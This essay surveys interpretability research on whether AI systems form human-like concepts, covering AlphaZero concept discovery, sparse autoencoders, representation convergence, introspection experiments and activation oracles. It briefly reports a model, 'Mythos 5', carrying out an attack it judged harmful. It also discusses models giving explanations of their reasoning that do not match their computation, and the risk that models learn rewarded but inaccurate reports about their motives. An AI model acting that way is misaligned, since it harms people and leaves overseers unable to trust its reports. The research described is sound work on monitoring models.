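Probes built from human definitions can find only ideas that people already have. An AI far better than any human may succeed partly by using ideas that people don't have, and its supervisors could easily miss a plan based on those ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to chess grandmasters.

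They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so whatever separates them is probably something AlphaZero learned late. For each position, the search had produced a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and others that it rated lower. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as they could manage, that satisfied

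v · h(preferred sequence, step t) ≥ v · h(worse sequence, step t)

at every step t, where h is the network's representation of the position. Such a direction v stands for something the preferred plan has more of throughout, such as active pieces. If the point of the plan is to avoid something, the inequality goes the other way.

This gives many directions, but a lot of them are useless or represent ideas people already know. A real concept should be teachable, so the researchers collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and used some of them to train a student, which was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished AlphaZero in less than 20% of the positions. The researchers then tested the student on positions it hadn't seen. Students trained on examples of one concept improved much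 more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test of teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. However, the filter measures novelty by how AlphaZero represents the games people have played, so an idea might pass as new even if grandmasters know it well but rarely get the chance to use it.

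Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
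| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small, because with results this mixed the standard error across the 13 concepts can't be much below 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure suggests.

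It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have realised that the answers were going to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think top players look for such moves anyway. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions, like the one used for the AI students, would have helped, but there are few world champions to recruit. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair.

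One of the concepts shows how hard it is to put what AlphaZero has learned into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero gave up a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what these two plans have in common. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4, although no one could name the concept.

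### What people had to supply

The researchers had to do a lot of work because they couldn't ask AlphaZero anything in words.

| Task | For AlphaZero | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Define a concept | Stockfish's formulas and 116 hand-written definitions | A word or a sentence |
| Find labelled examples | Positions from 100,000 human games, run through those definitions | The model can write and label its own |
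| Discover an unlisted concept | Comparisons of better and worse plans, followed by two filters | Ask the model what it considered, or use similar methods |
| Explain the concept | Puzzles with AlphaZero's moves as the answers | An explanation in words |
| Check the interpretation | World champions | Any careful reader, for everyday concepts |

Language saves months of work on most of these tasks. It also lets researchers study concepts that nobody has written a formula for, such as flattery. But chess has an advantage too, because many chess concepts have exact definitions. A program can tell without error whether a player has two bishops, whereas to identify dishonesty, researchers have to rely on labels from people or other models, which are sometimes wrong.

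The language model's explanation may be wrong too, as the tests with hints showed, so researchers still have to check it against the model's behaviour and internal numbers. AlphaZero can't explain why a move is good, but anyone can set up a position and see which move it plays and its estimate of who will win. Its search uses that same estimate to choose moves, which gives AlphaZero an advantage over the language model, because it has no separate account to give people that could be wrong.

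In other respects, a wordless system is easier to study in chess than it usually would be elsewhere. People have written about the game for centuries, databases hold huge numbers of games, and a conventional engine already contained many of the formulas. Every game also ends in a clear result. Researchers studying a wordless AI that ran a power grid or designed weapons would have much less to work with.

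### Recognisable features without words

Other wordless networks besides AlphaZero have recognisable features. McGrath and colleagues cite an image classifier with single neurons for snow and for mountain tops. People chose the categories it learned from, so perhaps it isn't surprising that they recognise some of what it learned.

Biology offers a cleaner test because people didn't write DNA. In 2025, researchers from the Arc Institute and the company Goodfire reported that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, had internal features that matched known structures, including the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out). In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou found features for binding sites and other known structures in a protein model. As with AlphaZero, researchers identified these features by comparing them with existing labels from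 human experts, so a feature for something biologists haven't discovered would have no label to match.

These findings weaken one part of the case for language models, because a network can evidently learn human-like concepts without human text when those concepts describe something both people and the network need to track. For example, a queen is worth more than a pawn to anyone trying to win at chess, and a gene has boundaries whether or not anyone has described them.

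The concepts that matter most for alignment, such as consent and broken promises, mostly have no counterpart in chess, so AlphaZero didn't need them to play well. Its success with king safety is therefore little evidence about whether another system without language would develop them. A system that had to deal with people would probably learn to predict when they feel cheated. But it might have no concept of fairness beyond that prediction, and researchers would have trouble finding out whether it did if they couldn't discuss cases with it.

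### Compared with what?

How much safer language makes us depends on the alternative. One critic of the argument that language models were lucky for safety argued that they may look worse for safety than hand-written programs. The AlphaZero research supports this point. McGrath's team needed 100,000 positions and a probe to find king safety in AlphaZero, whereas a programmer can look it up in the code of Stockfish 8.

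But readable code doesn't always make a program's decisions easy to understand. In the 1950s Claude Shannon proposed a chess machine that would search the possible moves exhaustively. Anyone could check each step of the search, but the full reason for a move might involve millions of positions. *Computers and chess masters* explains that people instead concentrate on a few promising moves. Also, nobody has written a program by hand that can do what language models do. AlphaZero beat the hand-written engines even at chess, one of the subjects programmers understood best.

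| Alternative | What people can inspect | What a language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | Named rules in readable code | Conversation and a much wider range of abilities, but worse readability |
| Vision or biology network | Features that match existing human labels | Conversation, and concepts about people |
| Self-taught network such as AlphaZero | Many familiar concepts, mostly in the earlier layers | Conversation, concepts about people, and much cheaper labels |

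AlphaZero is the most relevant comparison for the argument about luck because it resembles the self-taught agents that Leike had expected. It is less useful for judging Byrnes's brain-like AI, which could learn to talk. Researchers could ask such an AI for definitions, examples and explanations, which would save them most of the work that studying AlphaZero required. But they would have less reason to trust its answers than a language model's.

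## How human-like the concepts inside language models are

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can define "promise" and discuss hard cases, but a good definition doesn't show what goes on inside the model. People who say that a model has the concept of dishonesty might mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The claim that a language model has a human-like concept, such as honesty, might mean that the model uses the word as people do. Researchers can test this by giving people and the model the same cases and comparing their answers. These can include awkward cases, such as a car dealer who misleads a customer by saying only true things.

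People who say a model has a concept of dishonesty might mean that something inside the model matches the word. To show this, researchers have to find a pattern in the numbers the model computes that appears when someone is being dishonest and is absent otherwise, even in kinds of text they didn't use to find it.

Or they might mean that this pattern affects what the model does. Correlations can't show that, so researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the concept. If they suppress the pattern for dishonesty, the model should stop warning the customer about the dealer, but it should still be able to describe the car.

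A model's good answers guarantee little about its internal concepts or its behaviour. Mythos 5, for example, judged an attack harmful and carried it out anyway. Even when a pattern inside a model closely matches a human concept, it can be unclear what the pattern represents. A pattern that appears whenever a character lies, and also whenever a character acts on a stage, could be a poor representation of lying or a perfect one of pretence. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers need to know how a representation works as part of the whole system before they can say what it represents.

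### Splitting a network into features

Most neurons in a language model, the individual numbers in a layer, respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to find concepts by looking at single neurons. In 2023, Anthropic found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This is probably because a model needs far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

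A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It takes in a representation h, which might be a list of 10,000 numbers, and gives each of perhaps a million features a strength:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the representation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the lists eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants to reduce

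loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises the use of features, so most strengths end up at zero. Perhaps a hundred features out of the million are active on a given word. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that such methods assume the underlying representation is sparse. If it isn't, the penalty will still force the autoencoder to produce a list of features.

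The features come without names. To label one, a person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which the feature is strongest and writes a description. A model given only the description then predicts how strong the feature will be on new passages.

In 2024 Anthropic used autoencoders to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder on text alone. Others responded to deception, flattery and bugs in computer code.

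The labels people give to features inside language models are less precise than they sound, partly because people choose them by looking at the examples that activate each feature most strongly. Suppose a feature labelled "lying" is active on 90% of lies and 1% of other sentences. If one sentence in a thousand is a lie, about 8% of the sentences that activate the feature are lies. The feature might still be useful for finding lies, but an auditor who assumed that every sentence activating it was a lie would be wrong about most of them.

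### The same features in different languages

If a model has a concept of smallness, and not just a habit of writing the word "small", the same features should be active when it reads "small" and the French "petit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute built from features, to trace which features strengthened which later ones.

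Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, and many of these features were the same across languages. Separate features represented the language of the question and helped produce the right word for "large".

The researchers then changed the features in the original model. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" instead. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave a word for "cold". They could also change the language of the answer separately. So for this simple task, Claude had representations that matched the words and used them to produce its answer.

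The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Sharing features saves capacity because the model doesn't have to learn each fact separately in every language. But the shared features were more directly connected to English words than to words in other languages.

The tracing method has serious limits. Anthropic reported that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so the published examples are a selection of the cases that worked. Anthropic also reported that the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time.

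### What the features miss

Autoencoders leave out a lot of what a model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the original representations, GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing part could be noise or rare facts, but it could also include what safety researchers most want to find.

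The features also depend on the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of a Llama model from different random starts. The autoencoders had 131,000 features each but shared only about 30% of them. A larger autoencoder also often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so there may be no correct list of the model's concepts.

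In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from a practical test of autoencoder features, which was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including unfamiliar kinds. Ordinary probes did this almost perfectly, but probes that could use only a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give research on these features a lower priority.

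Those results are stronger evidence against autoencoders than against the idea that models have human-like concepts. The ordinary probes succeeded, which shows that the model represented harmful intent simply enough for a weighted sum to detect it. But the autoencoder learned its categories without labels for harm, and none of them matched "harmful" well. If a human word corresponds to a mixture of many features, people can still find that mixture, provided they already know which word to look for.

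### Why different learners might reach the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason for any capable learner to arrive at human-like concepts, which could make researchers more confident that a model's concepts will stay human-like. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, starts by observing that most of the detail in a physical system doesn't matter from far away. A balloon contains an enormous number of molecules, but somebody across the room needs to know only a few properties of the gas, such as its temperature and pressure. Wentworth thinks that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

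Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different internal variables. Each variable has to account for everything the two parts have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice wants a guarantee that her variable Λ will translate into Bob's terms, whatever he uses. She has one if, and only if, her variable can also be worked out from either part alone:

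Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature meets both conditions. A thermometer in either half of a tank of gas gives the same reading, and once you know the temperature, you can't learn anything more about one half from the motion of the molecules in the other.

Bob's variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's variable is something they share, so Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so his variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

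The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Both batches will almost always have the same majority unless the coin is very close to fair. If every bias is equally likely to begin with, the majorities differ only about 2% of the time. Honesty may be a little like this. You can't tell from one remark whether somebody is honest, but two people who have each dealt with them for years will usually agree.

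However, the guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. It also establishes only that a translation exists. If Bob tracks every molecule, his model determines the temperature, but Alice still has to find the right calculation. Some human concepts may not meet the conditions at all. Fairness, for example, probably depends on our social instincts in a way that temperature doesn't.

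Language models are poor evidence for the hypothesis, because they could have learned our concepts from our text. AlphaZero's discovery of king safety is much better evidence, but only about chess. A broader test needs learners that get different information about the same world.

### Pictures and captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's cave, with text and photographs as shadows of the same objects. The paper gives three reasons for convergence: a network that has to do more tasks has fewer ways to do them all, a bigger network is more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

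In an idealised world they can show where some networks would end up. These networks learn to give two observations a and b a similarity of

log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) )

plus a constant. This measures how much more often the observations occur together than they would by chance. If lemons and yellow things each appear in one scene in 1,000, and together in one in 10,000, they appear together 100 times as often as chance predicts, and the formula gives about 4.6. If every scene has exactly one picture and exactly one description, the number is the same in both, so a network that sees and a network that reads learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found some support for this with colours. Colours that people see as similar end up close together whether a program learns from images or from text.

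For their main experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar to it, and the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to its caption, then counted the matches. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

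They also recognised the main objection to their idealised world, which is that images and text can't convey all the same information. For example, a photograph can't show what somebody means by "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a solar eclipse can't be fully conveyed in a sentence. Most of the concepts that matter for alignment are more like freedom of speech, in that a photograph can't show them.

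Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity also reward size. Longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 chances. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, repeated the whole procedure many times, and rescaled the score:

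corrected score = (score − threshold) / (maximum − threshold)

The threshold is the score that shuffled data reach only 5% of the time. If the original score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is about 0.17.

The correction greatly changed the results for measures that compare all the distances between examples. For one of these measures, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 for the measure that counts shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

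Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that vision and language models have less in common than small tests suggest. In a set of about a thousand pictures, a photograph of a car may have few other cars to match, so both models pick those. With millions more pictures, the vision model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When the researchers searched 15 million examples instead of 1,024, the score for agreement between the two models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that had both learned from text, or both from images, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

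Another test correlated text and image models' rankings of similarity across a large set of labelled photographs. Their agreement was only 51–58% of that between two vision models. It was higher for broad categories, such as whether two photographs both show dogs, than for finer distinctions, such as which dogs are most alike. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

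Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict partly because they require different degrees of agreement. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million examples are much closer together than the ten nearest among a thousand, so some of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from a stricter test. Gröger's correction can also remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers. They consider it an open question whether models converge on overall structure. They give less weight to the evidence in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which reports agreement on a network of links that joins all the examples, because about 88% of the shared links merely join an example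 to its nearest neighbour.

The argument won't end until researchers agree on what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains why this is difficult. If the definition allows any stretching and rotation, almost any two networks match on a small enough sample, but if it requires identical distances, networks of different sizes generally can't match at all. This may be why *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but also says that nobody agrees on what the models converge to.

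*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models, with random parameters, scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, while trained models scored 0.612, so part of the similarity must come from their shared design. The trained models were also more alike in how they represented a problem than in how they solved it, and their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The exact scores deserve less weight than the comparison with untrained models, because size can inflate the similarity measure the study used.

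Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, about which captions within a category were most alike. They treat this result as a baseline, but it may be the most useful one for safety research on language models. If the models' other concepts are as similar, researchers who learn to read one language model have a good start on reading the next. The disagreement with vision models suggests that a system trained on something other than text would be harder to read.

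### Comparisons with people

Psychologists measure human concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. A collection of 1,854 everyday objects has about a billion possible sets of three. *How the mind sees the world* describes how Hebart and colleagues collected answers for 1.46 million of these sets, only 0.14% of the total, from around 5,000 people. They used the answers to estimate the dimensions along which people compare things.

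Du and colleagues (2025) put the same kind of question to language models, including one that could process images, and collected 4.7 million answers. They summarised each model's answers with 66 dimensions, most of which were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. This is strong evidence that models sort objects much as people do, but weaker evidence about the models' internal representations, because the researchers inferred the dimensions mainly from answers.

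Language models' concepts match human ones unevenly. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of 4,442 words. People and models agreed most about qualities like emotional tone, less about what things look or smell like, and least about the movements people make with them. This is unsurprising, since models have read about these movements but never made them. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues found that models form broad categories like ours but capture much less of our sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. As with the pictures and captions, models agree with people more about the category than about the detail inside it. This matters for safety because a powerful system would find loopholes in a concept like dishonesty in the less typical cases.

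Comparisons with brain data have produced more dramatic numbers, but these are harder to trust. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the reasoning behind such comparisons. If better models approach a shared picture of reality, and brains have that picture too, then whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best language models could predict nearly 100% of the variation that any model could be expected to predict in people's brain responses to sentences.

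Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024. Brain scans taken close together in time resemble each other, and the earlier study had put neighbouring scans in both the fitting data and the test data. With the data split this way, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted the scans better than the language models did, and accounted for most of what they had explained. The position and length of each sentence explained why untrained models had also scored surprisingly well. Language models may still resemble brains, but less than the headline figure implied.

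### Do machine concepts need new words?

If models' concepts only roughly match ours, using our words for them may mislead us. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) assumes that humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. It gives the example of a neuron that OpenAI found in 2017 and named the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a review was positive. That name encourages people to think the match is exact. A new name, such as sentiment with a small M for "machine", would remind them to check whether it is.

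"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" argues that we shouldn't expect scaling to close the gap between human and machine concepts. Inputs that fool models but not people will probably persist, and machines that surpass us will use ideas we don't have, as AlphaZero does in chess. The paper proposes adding new words to a model's vocabulary. Researchers leave the model unchanged and train only the list of numbers that represents the new word, using pairs of better and worse replies to prompts that contain it. The word then works in ordinary sentences.

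They tried three such words on Gemma, a Google language model:

- A word for obeying a length limit. Gemma had never managed the long replies they asked for, but with the new word it often did.
- A word for variety. Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found a randomly chosen number. Guessing evenly gives 69% after ten. With the new word, its guesses became much more varied.
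- A word for what Gemma itself considers a good answer. Replies to requests for something extremely good in this sense got an average of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, against 3.2 for something extremely "not good".

The first two experiments do little to support the argument, since English already has words for length and variety. Gemma had trouble doing what people asked, which is different from not sharing their concepts. In the third, more interesting experiment, the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", and Gemma replied that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. It apparently treated a refusal as about the worst answer it could give. Few people would have guessed this from the word "good", but the researchers still explained it in ordinary English.

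That seems to be the usual situation. With enough examples and patience, people can describe an unfamiliar concept in existing words, and they invent a shorter name once they need to mention it often. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such descriptions are possible but think they would be too long to be practical. They make a stronger point about wishful labelling when they ask why, if researchers had already found a model's concept of safety, the teams that train models to be safe weren't using it.

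### Clearer, then stranger

Chris Olah, who has led interpretability research at OpenAI and Anthropic, had a conjecture about how the concepts inside models would change as AI improved. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), reported it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah. Very simple models are easy to understand because they contain only a few numbers to read. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, and they use muddled versions instead. Stronger models have that capacity, so their concepts are clearer. Olah had seen this in image classifiers, where the better InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He guessed that the trend would continue until about human level, after which concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

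The rising part of the curve has held up fairly well. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features were less tied to a single language than a smaller model's, and better language models matched vision models more closely in the original Platonic experiments. But when Koepke and colleagues tested newer language models, the match levelled off even as the models' scores on reasoning tests kept rising. That could be an early sign of the turn Olah predicted, or the vision model, which they didn't improve, could have limited the match.

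Evidence about the falling part comes mainly from AlphaZero, whose later layers are largely unexplained. But AlphaZero may be strange because of how it learned rather than how good it is. A commenter on *Natural Categories Update*, a LessWrong post about whether networks share our categories, thought the source of the data was what mattered. A system that learns from human writing is likely to divide up the world as the writers did, while one that learns by exploring need not. On this view, interpretation gets harder just as AI passes human level, because people can no longer supply the examples.

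The two explanations lead to different predictions about language models. If greater ability makes concepts alien, a model's features should be most alien in the subjects where it most surpasses us, however it learned them. If the source of the data matters more, they should be most alien where developers relied most on reinforcement learning, including subjects where the model is still worse than a good professional. Researchers could compare the two explanations within a single model.

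## What researchers learn by asking a model about itself

People who wanted to understand AlphaZero had to study its moves, but researchers can question a language model about its strange behavior and get answers in fluent English. Those answers may be wrong, so how much they help safety research depends on how often they are correct and whether researchers can tell when they are.

### The model as a teacher

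Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that researchers should use conversation much more to understand models. Most methods for understanding a network inspect its internals. In agentic interpretability, the model actively helps a person understand it over many turns of conversation. It keeps track of what that person knows and finds confusing, and chooses its explanations accordingly.

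The definition has three core properties. The AI takes the initiative, for example by clearing up a confusion nobody asked about. The conversation lasts long enough to reveal misunderstandings. Each side builds a mental model of the other, so the person gets better at predicting what the AI will do.

Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, sets puzzles slightly too hard for that player to solve alone, and answers questions about them. The grandmasters who studied the real AlphaZero's solutions had no such help. Researchers could test what a student has learned from a model by asking for predictions. If a model has taught someone that it favours flowery prose, that person should be able to read new answers and predict which ones the model will rate highly.

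Kim and colleagues acknowledge the method's drawbacks. A conversation can miss important behaviour, so they prefer inspection for high-stakes safety work. The person's replies are part of the method, which makes experiments expensive and hard to control or repeat. Models often don't know why they do well at one task and badly at another, much as native speakers can't state the rules of their own grammar. The method also needs a cooperative model, and they regard the present, while models mostly cooperate, as a crucial period for catching up. Their examples are hypothetical, so the paper proposes the method but doesn't show that it works.

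Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, object that what a researcher learns by asking a model about itself depends on the path the conversation takes. If a user picks one of five follow-up questions at each of ten turns, there are nearly ten million possible conversations, and two careful people could reach different accounts of the same model. I think this problem is manageable, because researchers can return a model to exactly the same state and ask again with one question changed, which nobody can do with a human witness. Zhu and colleagues' more serious objection is that a fluent explanation need not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

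### How Claude adds

The standard example comes from a 2025 study in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced features through Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

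The method Claude described is the one schools teach, and the one people describe in the text Claude learned from. Claude learned both to add and to explain addition because doing so helped it predict text, but nothing in training required the explanation to match the method it used. There is no reason to think Claude was hiding anything. Still, an auditor who asked about something more important than addition might get an equally plausible and equally wrong answer.

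### Planting a concept

A model's description of itself can be true without showing that the model examined its internal state. For example, a model that calls itself a neural network is right, but it could have simply learned to say so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore sets a stricter standard. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The model must not have worked out the description by reading its own earlier output. It must also register the state before describing it, rather than just produce a word that the state makes more likely. Lindsey could test this last requirement only indirectly.

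Lindsey tested whether Claude models notice when a concept is planted in their representations. To get the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's representation of the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for requests about other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its representations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

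With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the publicly released Claude models in the study reported one. The model mostly failed to notice weak injections, and very strong ones overwhelmed it, so that it might describe a speck of dust as if it could see it. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

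To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. The model might also have said yes because doing so let it talk about the injected concept. Lindsey then allowed it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

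These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". If half of all trials contain an injection, a model that detects 20% of them and never raises a false alarm is always right when it says yes. But when it says no, there is a 44% chance that it has missed one. A "yes" would be less convincing if there were rarely anything to report. A hundred trials without a false alarm are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if only one conversation in a thousand contained anything to report, more than 99% of the reports would be false.

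In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in the model's representations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own choice. It seems to have used its earlier internal state to decide whether it had meant to say the word.

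### Trained to say no

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the planting experiment on models with public weights and traces how the detection works. Some features respond to the disturbance and suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". The table gives results for Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters.

| Version of Gemma 3 | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
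|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | About 40% | 42% |
| Trained as an assistant | 11% | 0% |
| Assistant with refusals suppressed | 64% | 7% |

The pretrained model's answers are useless because it reports injections just as often when there are none. The developers of another model, OLMo, published snapshots from each stage of training, so the researchers could see which stage produced the ability to detect injections. The ability was absent after OLMo was trained on examples of good replies and appeared after it was trained on pairs of better and worse ones.

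The bottom row suggests that developers have partly trained the ability away. Assistants learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, which seems to stop them from reporting things they could otherwise detect. A small trained adjustment worked even better than suppressing refusals, raising detection of concepts held out of its training by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants models to report on themselves, but researchers could check these answers only because they had planted the concepts. Nobody has a comparable way to check what a model says about a motive that develops during training. If people reward a model for interesting reports about its motives, it might learn to produce them whether or not they are accurate.

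### Translating representations into sentences

Researchers can train a second model to translate a model's representations, or activations, into English, so they don't have to rely on the model's own account. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes one such translator, a copy of the model that accepts a representation in place of a word and answers questions about it. A researcher might give the oracle a representation from the middle of a conversation and ask what the model believes about the user.

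Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers. Some questions are about the instructions the model had received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. Oracles also learn to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the representation. In a harder test, the oracle must report something the text never states, such as a fact researchers trained into the model.

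An activation oracle might answer correctly without learning anything about the model's beliefs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that the oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the model's representation and answer from that. If the text is a request for help with a burglary, any reader would guess that the model thinks the request is harmful. The researchers propose improving the training conversations and using representations from several layers and positions, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which further training leaves an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, so a model may be representing deception even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

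### A description good enough to rebuild from

To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't need them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first turns a representation h into a few paragraphs of text. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the representation, producing ĥ. Both learn to reduce the average of

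|h − ĥ|²

It is like describing a painting over the phone to someone who has to copy it. Quality is scored as it was for the chess probes, with 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for guessing the average. The two models score about 0.3 or 0.4 after first practising on summaries of text, and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

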